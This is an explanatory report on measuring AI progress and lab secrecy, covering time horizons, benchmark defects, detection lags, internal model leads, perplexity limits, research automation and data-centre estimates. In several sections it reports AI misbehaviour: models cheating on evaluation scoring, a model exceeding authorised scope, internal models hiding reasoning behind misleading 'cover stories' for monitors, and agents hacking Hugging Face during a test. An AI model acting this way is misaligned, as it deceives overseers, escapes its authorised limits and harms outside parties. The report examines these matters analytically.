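Results from inside the labs support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 35% of real research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from the ECI are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

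A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 22 months at the middle rate, if the exponential trend holds. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than the one on benchmarks. He bases this on a few months of data from OpenAI, which he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Another year of reports would test his claim far better.

### When the measurements break down

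METR's older suite has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. Because so few of the tasks are long, the estimate for a strong model depends on a handful of successes and failures. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three doublings above the bottom, which is about the same as the increase from 16 hours to a month of work.

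The shape of the curve adds further uncertainty. A few unexpected failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR (2026) reported in a March note on its modelling assumptions that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Cheating caused a much larger problem in June, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer and copying it. METR published three horizons for Sol that differ only in how METR scored such runs: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. Sol was almost four doublings short of a working month by the lowest figure and already past one by the highest. Those two figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress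 at the middle rate.

A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the run as a success is too generous. But counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the work honestly.

Benchmarks can also contain bad questions. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real faults in open-source software. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reported around the end of 2024 that the top score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

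Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct fixes, while leaked problems raise them by letting models repeat fixes they have memorised. The rise from 4.4% to 72% is too large for these defects to explain easily, but a gap of a few points between two top models could come from either.

Even a faultless benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it, because it can't measure how far their abilities exceed its hardest questions. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) argues that this rapid saturation reflects real progress as well as weak tests, since practical uses of AI grew quickly over the same period. He adds that AI once couldn't do some simple things that most people could, such as recognising an object in a picture, and that stable examples are now hard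 to find.

### What happens when tests lag behind models

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger. Testers estimate a system's level from the most severe capability that any test detects, so the estimate can equal the true level or fall below it, but never exceed it. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity *k*, the chance of having noticed that a system at level *y* has crossed a threshold *y\** is:

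1 − e^(−k(y − y*))

The chance of detecting that a system has crossed the threshold is zero at the threshold and grows as the system moves beyond it. Some delay is therefore unavoidable, though better tests shorten it. Bova and colleagues give examples on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and systems that gain one level per time step. Strong testing detects the crossing after half a step on average, while testing a quarter as sensitive takes 1.5 steps.

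They then let the sensitivity collapse above level 6, as it might if nobody had the money or time to write harder tests. The chance of never noticing the crossing changes as follows:

| | Strong testing | Weak testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally sensitive at every level | Almost 0% | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity collapses above level 6, threshold at 5 | About 10% | About 40% |
| Sensitivity collapses above level 6, threshold set higher still | Over 80% | Over 80% |

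In the last row, good testing at the lower levels hardly helps, because the crossing happens where there are almost no tests. METR's older suite was similarly limited for detecting a month-long horizon, because it had many tasks under 16 hours but none over 30.

Bova and colleagues show that if testers write only very hard tests, sensitive only above level 6, they have little idea how quickly danger is rising until systems are already past the threshold. The paper recommends dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests well beyond it.

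The numbers are illustrative, and real capabilities don't line up on one scale. The model also assumes there are no false alarms, but leaked questions and undetected cheating can make a real system look more capable than it is. Its main lesson holds despite these simplifications, because benchmarks can't detect a capability that nobody has written a test for.

### Would anyone recognise the alarm?

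Better tests would not help much if people disagreed about what the results meant. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that no event before AGI will make it generally acceptable to say that AGI is close.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat in the room and ignored it, only 10% did. People look to others to decide whether something is an emergency, and they don't want to be seen panicking over nothing. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

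Yudkowsky thought no clear signal would show that AGI was near, because researchers do not know which advance will be the last one needed. Even inventors misjudge their own progress. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also said he asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years, and they struggled to answer. He reasoned that if experts can't say what is two years away, their feeling that AGI is far off is poor evidence, and those who wait for experts to agree will probably wait too long.

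Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, took the opposite view in MIT Technology Review in 2020. He proposed watching for "canaries", achievements such as fully self-driving cars and competent AI doctors, which he expected to come well before human-level AI and leave time to respond. This works only if abilities arrive in roughly the expected order, and they may not. His canaries did not include research mathematics, where AI has since made some of its most striking advances.

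Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, challenged the psychological part of this argument in 2021. She argued that people often act on dangers, including climate change, without anything like a fire alarm, and that they can overcome fear of embarrassment by talking openly about the risk. If she is right, the lack of a single decisive signal matters less, because many smaller signals can shift opinion.

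*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, lists signs that would distinguish a fast path to AGI from a slow one. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. The signs include progress on tasks without clear right answers, widespread use of agents for long jobs, rising spending on data centres and at least one fundamental breakthrough a year. The essay says a fast path would probably bring major progress on many of these in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. But it says the most important sign, how much AI is speeding up AI research, might be invisible outside the labs.

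Outsiders could also set a trigger for action in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments commit to reassessing their plans once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand makes it harder to explain away later, but the measurement problem remains. A government that had chosen a month-long time horizon would have had to decide in June whether GPT-5.6 Sol had met it.

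The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 partly tests these views. METR concluded that the pace of AI progress at the company had very roughly doubled, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some prominent researchers became far more alarmed, while a sceptic objected that the report left out too much because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Yudkowsky's prediction of continued disagreement held up, but so did Grace's point, because several people who had doubted the more extreme warnings partly changed their minds without waiting for everyone else.

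### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecaster with a strong track record expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median member of its current expert panel is substantially underestimating progress.

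People who work closely with the tests have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, and an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By early March she considered her forecast much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

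The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction, at least at first. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI largely takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on track.

Later evidence on that verdict is mixed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi interprets METR's finding about Anthropic to mean that the company is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's figure for the length of real research tasks AI can complete is more than 100 times too high. Both could be right, because Zvi is comparing the scenario with the speed of progress and Naam with the reliability of agents on everyday research.

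Past underestimates of benchmark progress would be a reason to move AGI forecasts closer if forecasters misjudge AGI in the same way, but there is no track record to show whether they do. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against, and no forecast of AGI has resolved in a way that everyone accepts. A forecaster could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still expect AGI too soon, if the work that benchmarks leave out proves to be the hard part.

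## How far ahead are the systems that labs keep internal?

Most scores in public benchmark trends come from released models, but a lab's best system is usually one it has not released. The lab's internal lead is the gap between that system and its best released model. This gap can be measured in time, such as the months between finishing a model and releasing it, or in capability. Outsiders have dates for a handful of models, and much vaguer evidence about capability.

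### How long models stay inside

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on 14 March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT on the older GPT-3.5, so millions of people formed their first impression of modern AI from a model OpenAI had already surpassed. Some of them then used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft put it into its Bing chatbot in February and didn't confirm this until release day. During those months, OpenAI's staff, Microsoft and about fifty outside testers could judge the model themselves. Everyone else found out on release day, from OpenAI's own documents, that training had finished in August.

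Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but let only selected organisations use it. Two months earlier it had released Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the increase in Epoch Capabilities Index score from Opus 4.6 to Mythos into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would put Mythos at 87 hours. At METR's fastest doubling time of 89 days, that many doublings would take a little over eight months.

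METR's measurement for Mythos, 16 hours or more, is compatible with 87 hours but doesn't confirm it. Todd's projection in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is easier to check. He expected Mythos to handle tasks of about six hours at an 80% success rate, which would also have meant six months of progress in two months. METR's figure was about four hours, or roughly seven weeks' less progress at the same doubling time. Todd adds that Anthropic had been lagging on the index and may have caught up, or may have trained an unusually large model. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which is consistent with a larger model.

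OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope that people had authorised. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so it already had a successor close enough to completion to schedule its release. The newspaper's sources could know what OpenAI had decided and why, but a version number doesn't show how much stronger a model is. OpenAI has since released Astra 6.2, and holding back one version may have delayed public access to a newer model by only a few weeks.

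Outsiders have better dates for Anthropic, because METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company had three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. All three were still internal when METR published its findings on 5 November.

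| Model | Inside the lab by | Available to outsiders | Lead in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026, selected organisations only | About a month for those organisations, longer for the public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Release shelved | Unknown |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 21 September 2026 | Not by 24 November | Over 2 months |
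| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | Not by 5 November | Over 3 months |

These cases suggest a typical lead of two to seven months, although the figures for the mathematics model and Model 2 are minimums. The sample is also biased, because it contains only models that labs chose to talk about or failed to keep secret. METR's report includes a model that Anthropic trained in 2022 and never released, and outsiders can't count others like it.

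A three-month lead also matters more when progress is faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, three months brings almost as much progress as six months did before. A lab's lead in capability can therefore nearly double even if the lab keeps to its usual release schedule.

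Released models may even hide the acceleration. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in its technical document for Haiku 5.5, a small model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes models the company hasn't released. The difference is well within the margin of error. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the public data points could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it, and that the extra ones rule this out. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that labs can run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users. The number is a loose guess, but with that kind of advantage a lab could have an internal lead even if it released every model the day it was finished.

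### What the Axios sources could know

The broadest claim so far about the internal lead comes from *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some want to keep frontier models internal for good, while others want to stop training new ones.

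A researcher who has worked with one of these models can compare it directly with the public version, but someone familiar with the debates may only have heard colleagues' opinions of it. Mills could check whether the accounts agreed, but she couldn't test the models. Two dozen sources are also weaker evidence than two dozen independent observations, because people at the same company read the same internal messages and talk to one another. Some employees may have reason to stress how powerful the models are, either because they want a slowdown or because they own shares.

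Even developers may underestimate how capable their own models are if the models conceal their reasoning. Researchers have long watched for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

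Anthropic and OpenAI both responded as if the existence of stronger internal models were already known. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which suggests that the company has such models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If they slow releases more than training, the gap between internal and released models will grow. Two recent public results in mathematics also support the claim that the companies have stronger models internally, since both companies used unreleased models for this work.

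Outsiders can't tell from "far more powerful" how large the gap is, or whether either lab has AGI. Mills reports that no internal model yet far surpasses human intellect in virtually every field, which would be superintelligence or close to it. But a model could reach the much lower level of Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's scale without contradicting anything in her article.

### A break-in that exposed an unreleased model

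In July 2026 outsiders learned about an unreleased OpenAI model because it took part in an attack on another company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that it had been broken into between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's incident report says the company found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills, and moved to contain them.

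Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a hostile commentary on the Axios story, recalls that OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research did not publish fuller reports until 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Freedom Bunker says the agents were trying to cheat on the test, but METR's investigators thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked.

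Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but the evidence tying the attack to a particular model was in OpenAI's records. If OpenAI had not checked them, or had kept quiet about what it found, the public would have known about the break-in but not about the hidden model. The incident also showed only skill at hacking. The attack came from a large group of agents that included a released model, and outsiders can't tell how much the unreleased one contributed.

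Incidents of this kind will mostly reveal models that are good at hacking and badly contained. A lab with better security, or with a model whose greatest strength is chemistry, could go years without one.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

Labs sometimes disclose evidence about internal models on purpose. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure that the company had tracked privately for years. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he argues that a model's abilities come mostly from pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and that later training and prompting draw those abilities out. If so, the best single guide to progress is how well the model predicts text it has never seen. The usual score for this is log-perplexity:

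log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token)

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p*(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −2.41, and dividing by four and changing the sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.60. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

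Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, so GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.99, or roughly 2.7. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI links to this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
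| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing research questions |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Small differences in score compound with every token. The score of a model at 0.76 differs from GPT-4's by 0.15 per token, so over a 100-token passage the model assigns the correct text about three million times (e^15) the probability that GPT-4 does.

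According to Hindustan Times, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of its training data. A model is less likely to have memorised private code than a public benchmark. But no outsider can repeat the test. Code is also more predictable than ordinary prose, so these numbers aren't comparable with perplexities from other texts.

OpenAI has published evidence that its best internal system is ahead of its best product. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's graph shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and its next internal model. The practical meaning of that gap is much harder to judge, because Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects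 more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

### A limit that labs would agree not to cross

Pachocki wants to use the measure to slow development. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Developers would agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it. They might add further limits later.

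He worries that pretraining research may soon speed up as suddenly as mathematics did. OpenAI had given its models open problems for over a year with little success, but after an upgrade to the model at 0.76, answers came one after another. Simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so he thinks AI could find many of them quickly, perhaps as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

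PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. The proposal also comes from only one company. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found that neither his essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing to the proposal.

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Labs use different test texts and training data, so their scores aren't comparable. A perplexity score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also ignores advances made after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable even in principle.

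Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how much a given improvement matters. If the floor were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only about a sixth. Pachocki expects that close to the floor, small gains in the score will go with larger leaps in intelligence. If so, a limit that looks cautious could allow a very large advance.

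Log-perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs partly because they are averages per token, and labs split text into tokens differently. If two models make the same total error of 91 units on a passage, the model that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.91, while the one that splits it into 90 scores 1.01. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but each lab would still be testing on a text of its own choosing.

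*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a lower score also doesn't guarantee a more accurate model, because *perplexity* depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose there are only two possible tokens at each step. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.51 is right every time and scores 0.67. A more confident model that gives the correct token 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.30 the other time is wrong once in ten, but gets a better score of 0.13.

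### Why the score misses gains from reasoning

The measure's biggest weakness is with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. For 347 × 86 = 29,842, a log-perplexity test measures how much probability the model gives to the correct digits immediately after the equals sign, and a model may do badly at that. If it can first write down 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, it only has to add them. Reasoning training makes a model much better at using such steps, but does little to help it predict the next token of somebody else's text, which is all the score measures.

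According to Mowshowitz, the log-perplexity score on OpenAI's own graph hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Yet GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks' AGI test. An outsider who had watched only log-perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI was making little progress while its models became far more useful. A lab could also obey a perplexity limit and continue to advance through reasoning training, unless the agreement's "other measurements" covered that training.

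The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it's possible, since OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. He also mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Some independent evidence supports a real plateau, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because chips were scarce and researchers had found more efficient ways to improve performance.

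Mowshowitz considers the measure useful despite its faults. He would start by following successive models from the same lab, which avoids most of the comparison problems, and he has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. Cotra was also very glad to see the figures and called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit. One of her colleagues at METR preferred limiting perplexity to limiting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Microsoft's AI chief objected that the labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS.

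Pachocki's proposal would help outsiders most if someone other than the lab ran the test. Labs want to look advanced when they publish benchmark scores, but a lab approaching a limit would want to look less advanced than it is, and could do so by choosing a harder test text.

### Who measures the automation of research?

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on how much of their research AI now does. If a lab's models speed up its research, its internal systems can get further ahead of what the public sees.

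In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The rise is too large to be rating error alone, but outsiders can't tell whether an independent judge would have put the current share at 26% or 10%.

In the same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI had set a target of September 2026 and aims for a fully automated researcher by March 2028, according to Chiang's summary of an interview with Pachocki. Setting the date beforehand makes the claim more meaningful, but OpenAI itself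 judged whether it had met the target.

The agents succeeded at 35% of real tasks of four to eight hours, which are much shorter than a few days, so they seem like rather unreliable interns. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successes at that length still needed a person to step in. Both sets of figures can be right if "well-defined" excludes most of the work that researchers do.

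| Measure | What it counts | Who does the rating | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-perplexity | Prediction of unseen company code | OpenAI | Ignores reasoning training |
| Research led by Claude | Share of AI research that Claude leads under supervision | Anthropic, with its own models | No outside check of the ratings |
| Research intern | Well-defined tasks of a few days, under human direction | OpenAI | Low success rates on much shorter real tasks |
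| Benchmark acceleration | Growth in scores since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

The largest numbers come from staff surveys. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if employees really do half of the research process 12 times faster, but the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only about 1.85 times faster (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

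In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of an earlier risk report by Anthropic. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company's staff survey had a small sample and crude questions.

METR had much better evidence for its November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, and about 15 interviews. METR accepts free access to the labs' models but no payment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR attributed roughly 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and cautioned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look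 faster by comparison. OpenAI attributes its own acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. The companies may really differ, or one of the two estimates may be wrong.

Readers can't settle the question from METR's report because Anthropic redacted parts of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could give other developers a roadmap. His reason is plausible, and it will apply to almost any evidence of how near a lab is to AGI.

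In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company expressed less certainty in the document's private version. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the threshold was.

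### Could a lab keep an acceleration secret?

Anthropic invited METR in, and OpenAI published its graph by choice. A lab whose research had begun to accelerate much more sharply might prefer to say nothing, because rivals would race harder if they knew, thieves would have more to steal, and the government might intervene or take over the project. The lab would also lose less by withholding its best model if that model had become more valuable for doing research than as a product.

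Large engineering projects are hard to hide because they employ many people, and some of those people talk. The worry is that an AI lab could accelerate its research in secret because AI would take over much of the work that people do now. A few dozen researchers might direct thousands of AI agents, and most of the company's employees might not know what the agents had achieved.

Leaks would still be likely. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance per month of telling the outside world. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one of them speaks within a month is over 99%. If 20 know, the chance is 18% within a month and 70% within six months. The real chance could be lower, because a lab would choose its most loyal staff for such a project and they would influence one another. AI agents can also expose a project in ways that no employee would, as OpenAI discovered in July.

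A leak helps only if people believe it. More than two dozen insiders spoke to Axios, yet Freedom Bunker introduced its version of the story with "AI FUD is back" (FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt). Labs have made so many bold claims about their models that a true warning can sound like marketing. An employee with documents or test results would be more convincing, but would take a greater personal risk.

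Labs have reasons to release better models, because they need revenue and investors to pay for computing power, and they learn from how people use their models. A lab that stopped improving its products would soon lose business to its rivals. But it could sell models slightly better than the competition's while keeping much stronger ones for itself, and its customers would see a normal series of releases.

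Foreign spies might well find out about a secret acceleration in a lab's AI progress, and a lab or government that expected them to would have less to gain from secrecy. But an intelligence service would report to its own government rather than to the public. A rival state could therefore know about the acceleration while the lab's customers and most legislators in its own country did not.

These obstacles make it unlikely that a lab could hide a rapid acceleration for years. Hiding one for a few months would be much easier, since labs already keep models internal for that long without trying to deceive anyone. If research ran at four times its old speed for six months before outsiders noticed, they would be behind by what used to be two years of progress. Even at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, they would be behind by what used to be a year of progress.

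## What do data centres, staff movements and intelligence work reveal?

Labs can keep a model secret for months, but they can't easily hide the buildings where they train it. The site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, needs more land than 450 football pitches and enough electricity to serve the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Anyone with satellite images and public records can estimate how much computing power such a site holds. That computing power limits the size of the model a lab can train there, but not how good the model will be.

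### How researchers get from fans to chips

Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres around the world, using methods described in its *Methodology*. Epoch's researchers first find a site, usually through news reports, company announcements or planning documents. When they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling equipment around it or on its roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

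Cooling is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave a total of 210.5 megawatts (MW), and the water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. The next step converts cooling into IT power, the electricity that the computers themselves can draw:

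IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The number of chips follows from the IT power:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

Researchers can't see the chips in a data centre, so unless the company has named the type, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

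Outsiders can check the images against permits. Diesel generators pollute, so American data centres normally need air-quality permits, which list the generators and sometimes include blueprints. Backup power often matches a site's peak demand, but the largest sites increasingly have much less.

Product specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. But Epoch's estimates were almost exactly right at the two sites where it learned the true cooling capacity, and between 77% and 118% of a reference value elsewhere. Epoch had tuned the model on that reference data, so these comparisons somewhat overstate its accuracy. A fairer guide is Epoch's estimate that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

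The researchers can make larger mistakes if they misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

### Abilene, from megawatts to a training run

Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each, or 824 MW in all. Figures from six sources for each building's total power, including cooling, range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

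Crusoe, the site's developer, disclosed that each building has 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The power figures support this. Nvidia rates the chips in these servers at about 1,200 watts each, and Epoch multiplies by 1.74 to allow for other equipment, giving roughly 2,090 watts per chip. At that rate, 103 MW would run about 49,000 chips.

The whole site would then have 400,000 chips. Epoch expresses their speed in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match them. Abilene has about 1.02 million, with a theoretical peak of 2.02 × 10²¹ operations a second. The size of a possible training run is:

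training compute = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

If OpenAI used the entire site for a 100-day training run at 35% of its peak speed, the run would use about 6.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The speed is below peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this run would be about 290 times as large.

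| Step | Figure used | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IT power | 824 MW | Oracle has confirmed delivery of only six buildings (618 MW). Epoch infers the other two from the pace of construction |
| Chips | 400,000 | Crusoe's count may be rounded or out of date. At sites with no disclosed count, researchers must also guess the chip type |
| Peak speed | 2.02 × 10²¹ a second | Half as much if engineers train with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit |
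| Share of peak achieved | 35% | An assumption. A range of 25% to 45% is plausible |
| Length of run | 100 days | *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an Epoch study, assumes two to nine months |
| Share of the site used | All of it | Only OpenAI and its partners know |

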